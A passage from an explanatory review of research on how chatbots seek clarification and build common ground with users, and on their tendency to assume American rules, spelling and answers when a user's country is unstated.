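| Addressing a failure | Reformulation | The user asks the same thing in other words |
| Addressing a failure | Restart | The user opens a new chat within 30 minutes and asks again |

GPT-4o-mini did most of the labelling, and its labels matched the researchers' own reasonably well on a sample of 108 messages.

The study is best known for finding that chatbots clarified three times less often than people. In the same chats, users clarified in 6% of their messages and chatbots in 2%. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so the figure does not show that a person in the chatbot's place would have clarified more often. The difference in follow-ups is more telling. Users made nearly 16 times as many as chatbots, whereas users in MultiWOZ made only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.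 Some of this imbalance is natural, because a request such as "make it longer" counts as a follow-up, and users have more reason than assistants to make one.

Chatbots tended to write more instead of asking. In 45% of their messages, they gave more than the user reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues class this as disambiguating because a long answer may cover several things the user could have meant. For example, an assistant that doesn't know Aoife's country could list the Irish, British and American deadlines and leave her to pick one. Chatbots also acknowledged more than people did, often by repeating part of the request. The 2023 experiment found the opposite, but it counted only messages that did nothing except acknowledge.

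Users did much of the work of fixing misunderstandings. Repairs and reformulations made up about 23% of their messages to chatbots, compared with 7% of their messages to human assistants. In WildChat, 10.7% of returning users' sessions restarted a recent session.

Failures also tended to recur. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message addressed a failure was 12% at the start and rose to 30% if the previous message had also addressed one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. An early failure may cause later ones, since a model's wrong guess can carry over into its next answers, but a difficult or badly worded request would produce the same pattern on its own.

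### Testing whether models ask when they should

To test models directly, the researchers built a benchmark called RIFTS. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from a user's message alone whether the user's next message would advance the conversation, try to clear something up or address a failure. This is hard without seeing the assistant's reply, and the model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then selected the messages it had predicted correctly and most confidently, which gave them 1,740 opening requests.

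For each request, the correct response is a follow-up question, a request for clarification, or neither. "What causes tailbone pain?" calls for clarification, for example, while a user who wants to know which of two slogans is better needs no question. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They almost never asked anything, so they were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on 2% of the others. o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, did no better than GPT-4o.

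To address this, the researchers ran their forecaster on each request and added an instruction to ask a question when it predicted trouble. This raised Llama 3.1 8B to 54%. The result probably overstates how well this method would work in ordinary chats, because a forecaster of the same design, though trained on separate data, had selected the test requests.

RIFTS also defines a good reply narrowly. Someone with tailbone pain may prefer a list of common causes to a clarifying question, and a reply that stated an assumption and answered on that basis would fail. Every request is the first in its chat, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would still be using "Dublin" nine turns later.

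Newer models also seldom ask clarifying questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, November 2026) introduced VagueBench, a test made by removing information from complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points, with a focus on the economy, became "Help me work on this article". On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. All three companies had released newer models by the time the paper was published, and those models may ask at different rates.

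### When the partners can't see the same thing

Chat logs don't show what a user had in mind, so researchers also use tasks with a known right answer. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 to solve puzzles. One partner, the helper, could see a target pattern made of four pieces. The other, the worker, had 24 pieces, many of them alike, and had to rebuild the pattern from the helper's typed instructions. The person was the helper in half the pairs and the worker in the rest. Some helpers could also see the worker's board, while others had only the worker's messages. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more that reused the same pieces.

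Another model labeled each message as a presentation ("place the red piece at the top"), a clarification ("which red piece?"), a repair ("the one with three stripes") or an acceptance ("Done. What is next?"). In earlier studies of human pairs, people who could not see each other's work compensated by talking more, with fuller descriptions and more requests for clarification. But among the pairs that included GPT-4.1, those without a shared view solved fewer puzzles than those with one, used no more words, and clarified and repaired less. Most of their messages simply accepted the previous one. When one worker asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece.

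Human pairs improve with practice, as in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's Tangram experiment, but the pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 were no more accurate on the last puzzle than on the first. When partners did settle on names for things, the people did most of the adapting. For example, some helpers began to use identification numbers that GPT-4.1 had introduced, such as "ID16". However, the experiment did not test human pairs, and some of the earlier studies used speech, so typing may account for part of the difference.

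Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), tested whether models can detect unclear instructions. They gave recorded instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and had each model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one. The models spread their estimates more widely as the instructions became vaguer, from the equivalent of about four equally likely pieces for the most specific instructions to about 16 for the vaguest. Yet they rarely asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of turns, and GPT-5, which asked most often, did so on 16.7%.

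The models' estimates barely changed when the researchers added look-alike pieces, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The researchers also had 210 people judge recorded exchanges from the helper's position, with differing amounts of information. Those who had only the model's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones. Aoife is in much the same position when she reads "15 April".

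### Plenty of confirmation, little understanding

Models can also check a great deal with little effect. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the Tangram experiment for large vision-language models, which process images as well as text. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher picked them out from a set of 16. Each pair did this four times and could type as much as they liked. The study included 32 pairs of people, 39 pairs of one person and GPT-5.2, and 18 pairs with GPT-5.2 in both roles.

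The human pairs got 80% of the baskets right in the first round and more than 90% by the fourth, using fewer words each round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. When GPT-5.2 played both parts, accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. When a person described the baskets to GPT-5.2, accuracy began lower than in any other pairing and did not improve.

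People matching baskets to a director's descriptions usually replied "done" or "got it", while GPT-5.2 tended to repeat the whole description. In some sessions it ended every turn by asking for confirmation. Its instructions suggested confirming when necessary, but it did so whether or not there was any doubt. Sometimes the director corrected it and it still chose the wrong basket. These results support Traum's objection that a listener can repeat words without understanding them.

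Some errors weren't failures of grounding, as GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. The researchers had also turned off its step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick. When they let it reason and play both parts, it got between 92% and 100% right in the fourth round, though they ran each setting at most twice and its messages stayed long. High accuracy alone wouldn't show that models ground as people do. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025) found that pairs of models could do well on a shared task even when their conversations differed markedly from people's.

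### What two people could share, and what they have settled

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested whether models can recognise when two people have yet to reach an understanding, using dialogues in which one person guides another along a route on a map. The two people have slightly different maps, and neither can see the other's. If one map has two parked vans and the other has one, both people may talk about "the parked van" and mean different vans without realising it. The models read the dialogues and judged whether both people meant the same thing by each of 13,077 expressions.

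With only the text, Qwen3-VL-8B, the model the team studied most closely, recognised 59% of the cases in which the two people meant the same thing and 69% of those in which they had not yet settled what an expression referred to. Adding both maps raised the first figure to 82% but lowered the second to 52%. A written description of the maps had almost the same effect, while blank images made the model more cautious. Information about what the two people could both be talking about seems to have made the model more likely to conclude that they had agreed.

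Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model from the same family, instead became more cautious when it had the maps. All five models in the study were small. They judged other people's conversations and couldn't ask questions, whereas an assistant in a chat can ask the user whether something is settled.

### Acknowledging a fact and using it later

An assistant needs only Aoife's last message to acknowledge her country with "Great, so you're in Ireland". Using that fact nine turns later requires connecting a new question with her earlier remark, and a model may be able to do one but not the other.

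*Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tests the second ability with 400 questions about things people mentioned earlier in two collections of dialogues. The questions identify these things indirectly. One is about the colour of the sofa in the second house that "I" visited. The dialogues often mention several sofas, so a model has to work out which house came second and which speaker visited it.

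The researchers gave five openly available models the full dialogue, so nothing had dropped out of the context window. The models answered between 10% and 56% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the type of question, as graded by another model. People answered 87.5% correctly in a check of the questions. The models often confused what one speaker had seen with what the other had seen. Llama 3.1 8B, the model the researchers tested most, scored even lower when they replaced the dialogue with a summary, so assistants that rely on summaries of earlier chats may have similar trouble.

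The results are better evidence of the difference between the two abilities than of how well current assistants perform. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters and were already old by 2026. Worked examples and advice to keep the speakers' information separate raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores from 16–44% to 34–58% across question types. Aoife's case is also simpler, since she stated her country outright.

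### Why do models check so little?

The most common explanation is that developers train models to give a complete answer in one turn. In preference training, people or other models compare two replies to the same message, and developers train the model to produce replies like the preferred one. A clarifying question can easily lose this comparison because the rater sees only the question, not the better answer it might have led to.

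In their 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues tested how training affects a chatbot's use of questions and acknowledgements by training an open model, Mistral 7B, in stages. Training on example responses did not change how closely the model matched where a human supporter would use them. Preference training made the match worse for all three acts measured, and more of it made the match worse still. A likely reason is that 13.8% of the preferred replies in the training data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

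This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, but it has limits. Only agreement with people about when to use these acts fell consistently. After preference training, Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions but acknowledged more, and clarifications stayed rare throughout. Agreement was already poor before preference training, so that training can't explain the whole gap. The results come from small models, and companies don't publish enough about their current training to show whether it has the same effect.

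When Zhang and Bao's team gave Qwen3.5-27B an instruction encouraging questions, it went from asking one on 2% of the vaguest requests to asking one on 47%. They conclude that the model had this ability from pretraining and that later training had suppressed it. The experiment shows that the model could ask, but it doesn't show why the model rarely did so without the instruction, because the team did not test a version from before the later training.

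The instruction did not make the model much better at judging when to ask. It also asked questions about 43% of requests that were already complete, up from 2%. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 similarly asked more follow-up questions than human supporters when a prompt encouraged it to, but still at the wrong moments. Training worked better. Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-27B for questions that drew out missing information, and it then asked questions about 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of the complete ones. Their simulated user always cooperated, but real users may not.

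Some of the reluctance may come from pretraining itself. Shaikh and colleagues cite John Hewitt and others, who found that models tend to follow instructions even before anyone trains them to. Li and colleagues cite an argument by Brielen Madureira and David Schlangen that a model trained on finished transcripts is like an overhearer. It sees the questions other people asked, but never has to ask one to get information it needs. This could explain why models ask at the wrong moments, though neither team tested it.

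Another possibility is that models fail to detect missing information. The puzzle experiments only partly support this. The models could report uncertainty when an instruction was vague, but they overlooked the risk of confusing look-alike pieces.

Companies also shape this behaviour through system prompts, as Anthropic does when it tells Claude to address an ambiguous question before asking for clarification. Shaikh and Mozannar's team could not see Bing Chat's system prompt, so they can't say how much of its behaviour came from Microsoft's instructions rather than the model. A company may have good reasons to discourage questions, because the user has to use a turn answering each one. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that answering an assistant's questions may make users feel understood and less inclined to check an answer that is still wrong.

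## When the user has not said where they are, which country does the model assume?

Many people ask about tax, benefits or employment without saying where they live, and an assistant that doesn't ask where has to assume something. When models settle on one country for a question in English, they usually choose the United States, though they often compare several countries or keep to general principles instead. For a question in Chinese, they tend to assume China.

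### Guessing a country from clues

If Aoife had never mentioned Dublin, her messages would still contain clues to where she lives, such as her language, her spelling, the currency she charges in and the institutions she names. None of these is conclusive. People write English in dozens of countries, and "colour" is as normal in Mumbai as in Dublin. Few people outside Ireland mention the Irish Revenue, but someone who has emigrated and still lets out a flat in Cork might.

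Some words mean different things in different countries. *DialectLLM* (2026) gives the example of a shopping assistant asked to buy red pants, which are underwear in Britain and trousers in the United States. The request alone doesn't show which meaning the user intends, so the assistant would have to recognise the user's dialect from the rest of the conversation.

Bayes' theorem describes how to combine such clues. The calculation starts with a prior, which here is the share of people asking the question who live in each country, and adjusts it by how often people in each country would give each clue. In an invented example, 100,000 people ask in English when their tax return is due, all living in the United States, Britain or Ireland. Two per cent of the Americans end their message with "cheers", as do 6% of the British and Irish. Among those who write "cheers", 1% of the Americans, 5%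 of the British and 90% of the Irish also mention charging in euros.

| Country | Everyone who asks | Those who write "cheers" | Those who also charge in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80,000 (80%) | 1,600 (57%) | 16 (6%) |
| Britain | 16,000 (16%) | 960 (34%) | 48 (17%) |
| Ireland | 4,000 (4%) | 240 (9%) | 216 (77%) |

An Irish person is three times as likely as an American to write "cheers", but 20 times as many Americans are asking, so the United States is still the best guess. The euro is a much stronger clue, because an Irish person in this group is 90 times as likely as an American to mention it. Multiplying the prior odds by the strength of each clue gives the new odds of the United States against Ireland:

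20/1 × 1/3 × 1/90 = 2/27

Ireland is now more than 13 times as likely as the United States. The best guess can often be wrong. If an assistant gave the American deadline to everyone who wrote "cheers", it would mislead 1,200 of those 2,800 people.

The result depends heavily on the prior, and 80% may be far too high for a real chatbot. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues reported in *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT* (2024) that only 15% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States. The share is presumably higher among people writing in English, but an assistant that assumes they are all in the United States will be wrong about many of them.

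### An audit in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules a model uses when a question doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed the names of countries, laws and agencies. A bilingual researcher produced matching versions in English and Mandarin Chinese.

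Four of the seven models came from American developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions. In the first, the researchers added no system prompt. In the second, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant and should answer directly and concisely. In the third, they told it to give only its "single best response".

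This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written which answer, labelled each by hand according to the country whose rules it mainly used. An answer that referred to the Internal Revenue Service counted as American even if it never named the United States. Combining the rates that Wang and Suresh report for the American and Chinese models gives these percentages for all seven:

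| System prompt | Language | American rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries compared | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None added | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
| One answer only | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
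| One answer only | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

Without an added prompt, the models used American rules in about a quarter of their English answers and Chinese rules in about half of their Chinese ones. Most English answers did not assume a single country. Among those that did, answers from the American models assumed the United States 96% of the time, compared with 63% for the Chinese models.

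The language of the question mattered more than where the developer was based. With no added prompt, the Chinese models used American rules for 16% of the English questions and 1% of the Chinese ones. All seven models used American rules more often in English than in Chinese under all three conditions, though the size of the difference varied. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

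This pattern is a particular problem for people who live in one country and are most comfortable in the language of another. If a Chinese student in Germany asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance, the model may accurately describe another country's system. Someone new to the German system is also less likely to notice the mistake.

### What a forced answer can show

In the audit condition that allowed only one answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of their English answers and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their Chinese ones. The instruction to give one answer gave no hint of where the user was, so these figures, the audit's best known, show which country the models favour when discouraged from hedging. They don't show that three-quarters of people who ask in English would get American rules. For an assistant without that instruction, the 24% figure is a better guide.

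When told to give only one answer, the American models still chose a country other than the United States or China for 21% of the English prompts. In Chinese, this instruction hardly changed the share of answers that used Chinese rules, and 43% of answers still kept to general principles. Asking instead for a direct and concise answer left the American models about as likely as before to commit to a single country and made the Chinese models less likely to do so.

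The labels also don't record whether an answer names the country it assumes, so the audit can't show how often models leave that assumption unstated. "In the United States, most people must file by 15 April" and "You must file by 15 April" both count as using American rules, but an Irish reader could learn only from the first that the date may not apply to her. The audit also can't count wrong answers, because the prompts didn't come from real users.

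The prompts are unlike most people's questions. "Tax filing and payment procedures" reads like the title of an encyclopaedia article and invites a general overview, whereas "When is my return due?" calls for one date. Real questions might therefore get more answers about a single country, but they might also contain more clues about which country the user is in.

The prompts also still contained some clues to the user's country. Two of the English ones use the American spelling "labor", and the Chinese ones are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. A model that assumed mainland China therefore had more evidence than the language alone. Unlike Spanish or Arabic, Chinese has most of its speakers in one country, so the results may not apply to those languages.

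One person labelled all the answers. A second relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83%, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain such large differences between the languages. It is harder to rule out the effect of hidden instructions, which companies may add to models that researchers use over the internet. Wang and Suresh therefore describe their results as the behaviour of services, and don't claim to know whether it comes from training, translation or those instructions. *Location Not Found* (2026) also tests multilingual models for American defaults.

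### Questions from real users

American defaults also appear in answers to questions that people have asked chatbots, though less often. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 such questions in English on subjects including health, money and law, and put them to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each answer fell back on American laws, institutions or norms when the question gave no explicit sign of a country.

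About 9% of answers assumed a country when the user had not given one. Many of the questions, such as whether e-cigarette batteries can explode, have the same answer everywhere, so the rate is probably higher where the country matters. In a check against human labels that covered several kinds of failure, the judge missed more failures than it wrongly reported, which suggests that the true rate is a little higher than 9%.

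The overall rate of American defaults was 13% with web search and 9% without it, although Ceron and colleagues had expected search to improve the answers. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved significantly. A model can search for the current Irish deadline only once it has identified Ireland as the relevant country. A search for "tax return deadline" may return American pages.

### Recognising the country without using it

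A model can also work out where someone is and still answer for somewhere else. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, separate the two steps with a formula:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation)

The last term is the probability of each country given the clues in the conversation. The term before it is the probability of an answer if the user lives in that country, and the sum runs over all the countries. For Aoife, a model that assigns Ireland a probability close to 1 should give nearly all its weight to the Irish deadline. A wrong date could mean that the model inferred the wrong country, or that it inferred the right one but didn't use it in its answer.

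To test each step, the researchers wrote conversations with users from ten countries. Each ended with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer showed. The right answer was in Celsius for a French user and in Fahrenheit for an American. Some conversations contained no clue to the country, and others had one or two, such as the name of the French shop Fnac or a telephone number in the French format. In another version, the user named their country.

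The best model from each of four families named the right country about 80% of the time with one clue and almost always with two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering nearly closed this gap for the larger models, but smaller ones still had trouble.

When a conversation contains no clues about location, a model's defaults can be inconsistent. In most answers the models declined to guess a country, but the most common guess was the United States, and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 94% of the time. The models nearly always gave prices in dollars, but they mostly used metric units, although an American would normally expect Fahrenheit and miles. So the models don't seem to base their answers on one typical user, and a default in one area is a poor guide to the default in another.

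The study's prompts included an instruction to tailor answers to the user, which an ordinary question doesn't include. The only closed model in the study was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google designed for speed, so larger commercial models may do better. Units are also simpler than tax law, since a model only has to recall a convention that applies throughout a country.

### American spelling for British and Irish writers

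Spelling is one of the most visible of these defaults. In a 2024 study, Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. British spelling appeared in 40 percentage points fewer of the replies to British writers than of the writers' own messages, and American spelling appeared in 29 points more. Replies to Irish, Indian, Kenyan and other writers whose varieties normally follow British conventions also used American spelling more often than the writers had.

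The researchers also counted how often distinctive words and grammar from the messages reappeared in the replies. The model kept 78% of the American English features and 72% of the British ones, although most of the British features it kept are also normal in American English. It kept only one of the 26 Irish features. It kept a somewhat larger share of features from varieties spoken in countries with larger populations, such as Indian and Nigerian English, than from Irish or Jamaican English.

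Native speakers of the eight varieties other than standard American and British English also judged that GPT-3.5 understood their messages less well, and they found its replies more condescending. When the model answers British spelling with American spelling, it may still have detected the clue without using it, as in the test with units.

Later models still default to American English, though users can partly change this by asking. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) had ten models answer general questions in about 50 words. When the prompt asked only for "English", a classifier labelled 66% to 79% of each model's answers American. Asking GPT-4o for British English reduced the share of its answers labelled American from 79% to 45% on factual questions and from 77% to 35% on informal ones. The same request reduced the share for StableLM 2, a small model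 from a British developer, only from 74% to 70% on the factual questions.

The classifier had to label every answer American or British, even a short one with nothing distinctive in it, so some of the remaining "American" answers may have looked normal to a British reader. Nayeem and Rafiei also removed questions containing words that differ between the two varieties, so their results don't show whether a model would follow a user who wrote "colour" without asking for British English. The models they tested are also older than those most people use in December 2026.

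More recent evidence suggests that models respond weakly to clues about a user's language. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (November 2026) studied questions that mixed English with Korean or Chinese. Earlier conversation contained clues to which language the user knew best, but these had only a marginal effect on the language of the reply. Two models, EXAONE and Qwen, replied in almost the same mix of languages whether the user had a limited, working or native command of their second language.

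### Advice from the wrong country

In CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, recalls a business owner who was convinced that a tax-planning technique found with an AI tool would work. The owner showed the firm the prompt and the answer. The advice concerned American tax rules and would not have applied to a Canadian resident. Lewis says that using it could have caused problems with the owner's tax filing.

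This account comes from a named professional who saw the exchange, so it is better evidence than a general warning. However, the article doesn't name the AI tool or include the prompt, so readers can't tell whether this was an unfounded default or drift. Lewis suggests that such tools may miss the difference between countries unless users are "very precise", which fits an unfounded default better but doesn't rule out drift.

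Dext, which supplied the article, also has a commercial interest. It sells bookkeeping software, and the article ends by promoting Dext's AI product for accountants. In a survey Dext commissioned of 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers, 76% said their clients used public AI tools for tax advice. According to the article, half of businesses had lost money through incorrect AI advice, but that figure covers every kind of mistake and doesn't show how many came from using another country's rules.

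Evidence about employment advice is weaker. Wang and Suresh cite a guide from the website Yerty, which warns that general chatbots bring foreign law into British employment disputes and miss tribunal deadlines. As they describe it, the guide's warning is general and doesn't report a particular person's case.

Lawyers and judges in the United Kingdom have nevertheless learned to look for signs of American influence. The judiciary's first guidance on AI, in December 2023, warned that chatbots' view of the law could lean towards American law, as Popular Science's *New UK guidelines for judges using AI chatbots are a mess* reported. A later version lists American spelling and references to overseas cases among the signs that someone has used a chatbot, according to New Law Journal. In *Grapple Law AI Claim Generators and What Respondent Solicitors Need to Know*, the barrister Emma McIlveen names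 American spelling and non-existent legal authorities as signs that an employment claim was drafted with AI. These signs may help a lawyer decide which documents to check, but they don't establish that the chatbot applied the wrong country's law, because a claim with American spelling can still apply British employment law correctly.

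## Do these defaults come from the training data?

Training data partly explains these defaults. American spelling and American websites dominate the English text that models learn from, and base models already predict American English more easily. However, instruction tuning strengthens the bias toward American answers, and models often fail to give local answers that they have learned.

### Four possible causes

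Suppose an assistant gives Aoife the American deadline before she has said where she lives. At least four things could have caused the mistake, and each would leave different evidence:

| Possible cause | How it could produce "15 April" | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The model has read far more about American tax than Irish tax | The base model already prefers American answers, and changing the text changes the preference |
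| Instruction tuning and ratings | The example answers, or the people rating answers, favour American ones | The tuned model gives American answers more often than its own base model |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the Irish date | It still gets the date wrong when the question names Ireland |
| Provider settings | Hidden instructions tell the model to assume the United States, or to give only one answer | The preference disappears when researchers run the model without those instructions |

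These causes can combine. A model might learn in pretraining to default to the United States, and a system prompt that requires short answers might then keep it from mentioning anywhere else. Companies rarely publish their training data or the early versions of their models, so most of the evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download.

### How American is the training text?

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a large collection of English web pages used for pretraining. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each had 0.1% as many or less. Hosting location is a rough guide to where a page comes from, since an Irish accountant's website may be hosted on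 a server in Virginia.

Nayeem and Rafiei counted uses of 1,813 pairs of American and British variants in six pretraining collections. American spellings made up 73% of uses in Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books, the lowest and highest shares among the six. For differences in vocabulary, the American share was lower, at 61% to 75%. They also checked 21 public datasets used for instruction tuning and preference training, and all 21 favoured American English. Overall, 76% of nearly 29 million variants were American. An explanation based on training data therefore has to cover both pretraining and these later stages.

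The same preference appears in the models' predictions. Nayeem and Rafiei tested ten models on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether one form was American or British. All ten, including five base models, predicted the British versions less well. The difference was larger in each tuned model than in its base version, but Nayeem and Rafiei say that only a controlled experiment could show that tuning caused the increase.

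However, a page's spelling is an imperfect guide to which country's law it describes, and neither audit counted how many pages give each country's filing deadline. *DiSCo* (2026) instead draws conclusions about training data from models' answers. When six models had to choose among 12 cultures without any information about the user, they chose the United Kingdom or the United States about 35% of the time, twice the share expected by chance. The paper attributes this to unbalanced training data because all six models showed the pattern. But similar instruction tuning could also make models from different companies behave alike.

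Adding training text from a region doesn't always have the expected effect either. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested AceGPT-7B, a model with further training on Arabic text, and found that its survey answers did not move towards Arab values. The paper attributes this to the survey, which had ten questions in English. The study concerns values rather than facts such as deadlines, so it is weak evidence about Aoife's problem.

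### Testing defaults in twelve languages

The broadest test of these defaults is LocQA, which Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Location Not Found*. It has 44 questions about facts that vary by country, such as the emergency phone number, the retirement age and the start of the fiscal year. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the answers for 49 combinations of language and country, which gives 2,156 answers. LocQA pairs Spanish with 20 countries, English and French with seven each, and Japanese with one. The annotators had to avoid revealing the country in their translations. In Hebrew, for example, they used a general word for "parliament", since "Knesset" would point to Israel.

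The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no other instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the answers in each reply, and its judgments matched people's in 92% of a sample of 80. Many of the 32 were open models, which do not depend on a company's hidden system prompt, so provider settings can't fully explain the results. Those settings can still strengthen a default, as the instruction to give a single answer did in Wang and Suresh's audit.

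Counting American answers would exaggerate the problem, because an American answer is sometimes right elsewhere too. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the overlap:

B = P(observed) − P(expected)

P(observed) is the share of questions for which the model's reply includes the American answer. P(expected) is the share of the language's countries where the American answer is also correct, averaged over all questions. A positive B means the model gives American answers more often than expected from this overlap.

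For example, suppose a model answers three questions in French, for which LocQA covers Belgium, Canada, the Democratic Republic of Congo, France, Haiti, Mali and Switzerland:

| Question | American answer | Countries where it is also correct | Does the reply include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the international dialling code? | +1 | 1 of 7 (Canada) | Yes |
| What shape is a stop sign? | Octagon | 7 of 7 | Yes |
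| When was the constitution signed? | 1787 | 0 of 7 | No |

The model gave the American answer to two questions out of three, so P(observed) is 0.67. P(expected) is (1/7 + 7/7 + 0/7) ÷ 3, or 0.38. Subtracting it from P(observed) gives a bias of 0.29. Without this correction, a correct answer about the shape of a Belgian stop sign would count as evidence that the model favours the United States, because American stop signs have the same shape.

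Mor-Lan and colleagues averaged this score across the 11 languages other than English. American answers should have appeared in 26% of replies but appeared in 50%, an average bias of 0.24. Scores ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, to 0.42 for Grok 4.

The correction assumes that each reply gives one answer, which is a weakness. Suppose a model responds to the French question about dialling codes by listing the codes of all seven countries. Its list includes +1 because of Canada, so P(observed) is 1 while P(expected) is 1/7. The model scores 0.86 on this question even though it hasn't favoured the United States.

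### Extra answers and wrong ones

An American answer can do more or less harm depending on what else the reply contains. The researchers distinguish four forms of the bias:

| Form | What the model does | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Adds the American answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for a dialling code, it lists South Korea, the United States and Japan | 17.5% |
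| Selection | Chooses an answer that fits the United States and only some of the language's countries | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gives 911, which works in Mexico but isn't Spain's number | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the American one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gives the date of the American one | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the United States | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, it compares Spanish with English | 1.4% |

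The most common form is also the least harmful, because a reader in Seoul who sees three dialling codes labelled by country can pick the right one. Erasure, the form closest to what happened to Aoife, affected about one reply in 15.

The bias also varied by subject. On questions about government and infrastructure, American answers appeared in 41% of replies, compared with an expected 10%. On the three questions about law, they appeared in 59%, compared with an expected 54%. Two of those three questions ask whether something is illegal or can lead to a fine. Countries often share an answer when so few are possible, so the small gap doesn't mean that models are more careful about law.

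### Larger countries get more attention

Models also favour some countries over others that share a language. To measure this, Mor-Lan and colleagues divide a country's share of the matching answers in the model's replies by its share of the dataset. A score of 1 is neutral, and a higher score means the country is over-represented. In English, the United States was over-represented, while South Africa, New Zealand and Australia were under-represented. In French, models favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over countries such as Honduras and Bolivia.

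These scores rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in the number of speakers. A country with 50 million speakers would score about 0.19 higher than one with 5 million, and one with 500 million would score another 0.19 higher. A logarithmic curve explained 41% of the variation between countries, compared with 14% for a straight line.

The researchers attribute the pattern to how models are trained. It fits the idea that models learn more about larger countries, but a country with many speakers doesn't always have much text in the training data. The Philippines, for example, has tens of millions of English speakers but very few pages in C4. More than half of the variation also remains unexplained, and wealth or internet access could account for some of it.

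### What instruction tuning changes

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open base models with their instruction-tuned versions to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. The models had 4 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from families including Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. A base model may continue a question without answering it, so the researchers first gave both versions three solved examples whose answers are the same everywhere, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

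In every model family, the tuned models had a stronger bias towards the United States, but they tended to treat countries that share a language more evenly. This is probably because tuned models list more answers. When asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a base model may give only one country's number, while a tuned model may list several. The longer list makes any one country less dominant, but the added answers often include the United States.

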